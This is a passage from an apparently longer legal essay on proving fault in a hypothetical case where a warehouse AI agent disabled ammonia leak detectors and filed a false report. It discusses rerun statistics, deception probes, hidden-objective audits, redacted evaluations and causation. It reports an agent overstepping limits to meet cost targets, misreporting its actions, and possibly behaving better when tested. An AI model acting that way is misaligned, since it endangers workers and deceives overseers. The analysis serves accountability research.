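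The developer will have a test report of its own. Before release, it ran the agent 300 times on tasks of this kind and saw no failures. That sounds reassuring, but an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent runs without a failure:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

At the usual 95% confidence, the report's results don't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. To support a claim that the system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

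The two sets of results are also inconsistent. An agent that failed in 4.1% of runs would pass all 300 of the developer's tests only about once in 285,000 attempts. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so the two tests must have differed in some important way. The developer's version may have had no cost target, or the drivers' expert may have given the agent an unusually strong incentive to switch off the detectors. The agent may also have recognised that the developer was testing it and behaved better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. The court would probably learn more from finding the difference than from either result alone, and each side's expert could start by running the other's test.

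### Evidence from inside the model

Reruns measure how often the agent misbehaves but don't explain why. Interpretability researchers look for explanations in the numbers a model computes while it runs. Courts don't seem to have ruled on whether interpretability findings are admissible, and the answer should depend on the method.

A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that appears when a model writes something deceptive. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's models. When they set the threshold so that a probe flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. A judge applying Rule 702 would welcome an error rate like this. But the researchers thought the probes weren't yet a robust defence against deception, and the error rate may be different on records from a refrigeration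 plant. Suppose a probe catches 39 of the agent's 41 bad runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 959, it will raise about ten false alarms. If the false alarm rate on plant records is 10%, it will raise about 96, and most of the runs it flags will be harmless.

Naming the parts of a model is riskier. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activity into thousands of "features", which researchers label by what seems to activate them. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, from different random starting points, and in one set-up only about 30% of the features matched. If an expert testified that the agent's "concealment" feature was active before the false report, the first question should be whether a second autoencoder finds the same feature.

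An intervention would be better evidence. If researchers think that some internal activity drives the behaviour, they can suppress it and run the agent another 1,000 times. A fall from 41 bad runs to five would be strong evidence that they are right, if suppressing other activity of the same size made no difference. A judge can assess that as an ordinary controlled experiment, without accepting any theory about what the activity represents.

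All this requires access to the weights. In another 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model prompts failed. An objective that nobody had planted might be harder to find, but the result is a strong argument for letting the drivers' expert do more than send prompts.

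Under Rule 702, a well-controlled intervention should usually be admissible, and so should a probe if someone has tested it on similar records. A labelled feature without other supporting evidence should not be. Courts in states like New York, which still require general acceptance in the field, may exclude all three for some time.

### What did the developer know?

The developer's knowledge matters for negligence and for punitive damages. The best evidence of it is inside the company, in test results, staff messages and complaints from other customers. Published research can help show what the developer ought to have known. After October 2026, for example, a developer would have difficulty arguing that nobody could have expected that penalizing a model's written reasoning would hide its shortcuts.

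Even outsiders with good access may not be able to reveal what they saw. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard even to describe. A court investigating ammonia leaks could easily face the same restrictions, though the subject is very different.

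Outside assessments don't always lose so much to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A company may also word things differently in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, though by a factor of less than two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR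 agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate but left out the uncertainty. If the warehouse agent's developer had told its customers that the agent "does not" alter safety settings, but had privately told an evaluator that it might, the jury should see both statements.

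Unlike METR, a judge can order the full report disclosed only to the lawyers and their experts. An evaluator's conclusions alone wouldn't be enough at trial, because the other side can demand the facts behind an expert's opinion.

Developers can reasonably object that companies may commission fewer private assessments and write less down if those assessments end up as exhibits. A few American courts have shielded candid internal reviews for that reason, but most have refused to. Shielding the assessments in this case would deprive the drivers of the best evidence of what the company knew. Courts could reduce the harm to testing by treating a prompt response to a bad result as evidence of care, and the absence of any relevant test as evidence of carelessness.

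### What caused the injuries?

The safer version of the agent misbehaved in eight runs of 1,000 and the original in 41. The excess share is the part of the original's failures that the instruction seems to have prevented:

(41 − 8) ÷ 41 = 33 ÷ 41 ≈ 80%

The drivers have to show that the missing instruction more likely than not made the difference, which means a probability above 50%. The excess share passes 50% when the original fails more than twice as often as the safer version, and here it fails about five times as often. American courts have applied this doubling rule in cases about drugs and chemicals, including when the *Daubert* families lost for the second time in 1995.

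Chance could have affected both counts. At 95% confidence, the original's true failure rate is probably between 3.0% and 5.5%, and the safer version's between 0.4% and 1.6%. The excess share is probably between about 59% and 91%, entirely above 50%. If the expert had run each version only 100 times and counted four failures for the original and one for the safer version, the excess share would have been 75%, but the results would also have been consistent with the instruction making the agent worse.

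Even a precise excess share may not equal the probability that the instruction would have prevented this accident. Suppose the expert could pair the runs so that both versions faced the same random draws. If the safer version's eight failures all came in runs where the original also failed, the instruction prevented 33 of the 41. If they came in eight other runs, it prevented all 41 and caused eight new ones. Both cases produce the same totals, so the probability for a typical failure could be anything from 80% to 100%. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has long criticised courts for treating the excess share as the probability of causation. In this respect the mistake hurts the drivers, because their 80% is a minimum.

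An average can also mislead a court to the developer's disadvantage. Suppose the plant's files sometimes contained a maintenance note describing the detectors as faulty, and the expert included that note in 100 of the 1,000 runs of each version.

| | Runs of each version | Original fails | Safer version fails | Excess share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With the note | 100 | 9 | 7 | 22% |
| Without the note | 900 | 32 | 1 | 97% |
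| All runs | 1,000 | 41 | 8 | 80% |

If the note was in the files on the day of the accident, 80% is the wrong figure to give the jury. The 22% figure is based on too few failures to be reliable, so the expert should run both versions several thousand more times with the note in place.

The drivers also have to connect the silent alarm to their injuries. If a working alarm would have got them out in time in 90% of such leaks, the instruction would have saved them with a probability of about 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%, assuming the two probabilities are independent. If a working alarm would have got them out in only 60% of leaks, the probability falls to 48%, and they could lose on an ordinary question about valves and exits. But 80% is a minimum, so they could still argue for a combined probability nearer 60%. Their case against the warehouse company is stronger because a locked setting would have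 stopped the agent in all 41 runs.

### The same case under the five views

| View | What it supplies here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The parties should teach the court | The maintenance note, which the developer's lawyers have every reason to look for | Tests that a company's consultants ran and never mentioned |
| Courts should hear outsiders | Research on unmentioned shortcuts, for an appeal court deciding how to treat written reasoning | What this agent did in this warehouse |
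| Judges should have neutral help | Reruns that neither side controls, and advice on whether a company can really not search its logs | Anything the companies deleted before the appointment |
| Judges should be the experts | An early order that names the weights, the settings and the original reasoning | The staff and equipment to run 2,000 tests |
| Claimants should have less to prove | A result even if the weights are gone | How to divide the blame between the two companies |

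The party method has an advantage here that it often lacks, because the defendants are rivals. The warehouse company has a reason to expose bad training, and the developer has a reason to show that the warehouse left the detectors unlocked. But all three sides might be willing to tell the jury that the agent "went rogue". The phrase helps the drivers by implying that the product was dangerous, the developer by implying that nobody could have foreseen the behavior, and the warehouse by implying that no instruction would have helped. The last two implications are misleading, since a test could have revealed the behavior and one extra sentence in the agent's instructions made it much rarer.

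An independent researcher could correct that in an amicus brief, but the people who know most about a developer's agents may have signed confidentiality agreements like METR's. They may be more useful investigating an accident directly. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how agents behaved and reasoned in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A court could commission a similar investigation under Rule 706, on terms that let the parties see the evidence.

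For injuries this serious, the best combination would start with a judge who knows enough to issue the preservation order in the first week. A neutral expert would then run tests that both sides helped design, and the parties' experts would challenge the results before trial. Without the parties' involvement, the neutral expert might never have heard of the maintenance note. If each run costs $5 in computing, the 2,000 runs would cost $10,000, though building a realistic simulated plant could cost much more.

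A smaller claim couldn't support that expense. In such a case, it would make sense for the court to presume a defect if the developer had failed to keep the weights or refused to let anyone test them, somewhat as the EU's new rules do when a company withholds evidence. Developers could avoid the presumption by allowing tests and keeping the weights, which would cost about as much as a hard drive. But the presumption works badly if the judge has no technical training and no neutral help. The developer would try to rebut it with 300 runs in which the agent behaved well, and such a judge could easily accept them as proof that the agent was safe.

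A private technical adviser combined with redacted evidence would be worse. Even if the adviser understood everything perfectly, the drivers couldn't dispute the evidence or the adviser's explanation of it, and the appeal judges would have little to review.

Some agents also keep notes from earlier tasks and consult them later. If the warehouse's agent had been doing this for months and nobody had saved the notes, 1,000 reruns using only the weights would test a different system from the one that switched off the detectors. Neither a neutral expert nor a trained judge could recover the notes, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on who had the burden of proof.
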